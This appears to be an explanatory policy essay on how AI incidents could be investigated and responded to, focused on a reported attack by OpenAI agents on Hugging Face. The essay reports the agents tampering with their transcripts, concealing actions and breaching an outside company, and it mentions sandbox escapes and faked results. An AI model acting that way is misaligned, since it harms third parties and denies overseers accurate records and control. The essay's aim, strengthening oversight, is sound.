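| | Air accident investigation | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A government agency | The company whose agents carried out the attack |
| Who sets its scope | The agency | The company, by agreement with the investigators |
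| Access to evidence | Legal power to demand it | Requests that the company could refuse |
| Typical length | A year or more | Six days on site over about three weeks |
| Control of the final text | The agency | The investigators, subject to the company's redactions |

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can tamper with the record of what it did, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts. Investigators therefore need records that the agents can't access.

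Unlike air crash investigators, who can't crash the same aircraft again, AI investigators could run a model hundreds of times in a similar situation and see how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to do this, search the training data and interview staff. Researchers could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators never got to run the model mainly responsible, so they could describe what it did but not test why it did it.

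A lawsuit might produce more evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Lawyers in such a case can demand documents, but because they are trying to prove fault, the company has good reason to disclose as little as possible. The evidence also might not settle how to interpret the attack. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames OpenAI's culture, while OpenAI replies that every major AI company has the same problem.

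### Can a demonstration replace a real event?

Researchers could also demonstrate a danger without waiting for an incident. The US Government Accountability Office did this with a covert test of four leading chatbots. Within 12 hours, each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, responded by planning hearings, so a demonstration can prompt a politician to act, at least one who was already interested.

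OpenAI replied that the test had used an old version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were much safer. Companies can raise this objection to almost any demonstration, because they release new models during the months a careful test takes.

A more basic problem is that a staged test encourages the behaviour it is meant to detect. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in a contrived test 80% of the time, and a safe one 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to only about 13% after seeing it misbehave. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 2% chance of breaking out unprompted, and a safe one a 0.2% chance. Seeing an unprompted break-out should raise the same person's estimate from 10% to about 53%. People who discount staged results are therefore often reasoning correctly.

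Better design can make demonstrations more convincing. Researchers can run the same test on a model they expect to behave well, as Anthropic did when it compared a model before and after training it to cheat. They can publish every run, including those where nothing notable happened, and let sceptics choose the set-up beforehand. But a demonstration still won't harm anyone who didn't agree to take part. Arnold and Llerena note that the Hugging Face attack seemed more real to many observers than earlier examples of cheating, partly because it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

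### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Sceptics who help design a test could also agree in advance on what should follow from each result. AI companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale of five severity levels to help policymakers decide when to intervene. The scale adapts "indications and warning", a method for spotting threats early by tracking agreed signs. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends mainly on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but at Level 4 that ability may be breaking down, and the AI may be hiding its actions or working against the systems meant to keep it safe.

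In the Hugging Face attack, the agents concealed some of their actions and harmed an outside company, which suggests Level 4, but people could still stop them, which suggests Level 3. Officials who had promised to act at Level 4 could have spent weeks arguing about whether the attack qualified.

A commitment based on a plain fact would be harder to dispute. For example, a company could promise that if one of its models breaks into an outside organisation's computers during a test, the company will stop using that model until outsiders have rerun the test. Someone outside the company would have to decide whether the condition had been met.

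Voluntary promises have a poor record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do. In September, three state lawmakers called on companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. Such an agreement would remove the excuse about competitors only if all the main companies joined. Newsom's experts would go further by letting state officials shut down a dangerous system if its developer refused to act.

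### How a warning system could fail

Automatic responses make false alarms more disruptive. If a trigger has a 5% chance of going off by mistake each month, there is about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A company that had to stop training each time would soon campaign to abolish the rule, and officials might start to ignore it. It would be safer to begin with a less disruptive response, such as a mandatory investigation, and save shutdowns for cases where the investigation finds a serious danger.

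Exaggeration causes similar damage. Khlaaf argued in July that words like "rogue" lead to "groupthink", as Common Dreams reported. Early accounts of the attack were also wrong about what most of the agents were trying to do. If officials act on a dramatic story that later turns out to be wrong, people have a good reason to distrust the next one. This is a reason to report incidents quickly but wait for an investigation before drawing large conclusions.

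Frequent reports could also make incidents seem routine. METR had documented 44 by May 2026, ranging from faked results to sandbox escapes, and Bonta now speaks of 80. Such totals mix trivial events with alarming ones. Aviation handles this problem partly by leaving most near misses to specialists. Pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, and safety experts study the reports for patterns. AI regulators could do the same, but they would need to publish the serious incidents in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

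Finally, legislators tend to write rules about the incident they have just seen. OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That closely describes the Hugging Face attack, but it would miss agents that took over only their own developer's computers. OpenAI separately calls for stronger protection of internal systems, but this would not by itself require developers to report failures. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators revise the list of reportable incidents as they learn more, so that adding a new kind of failure wouldn't require a new law.
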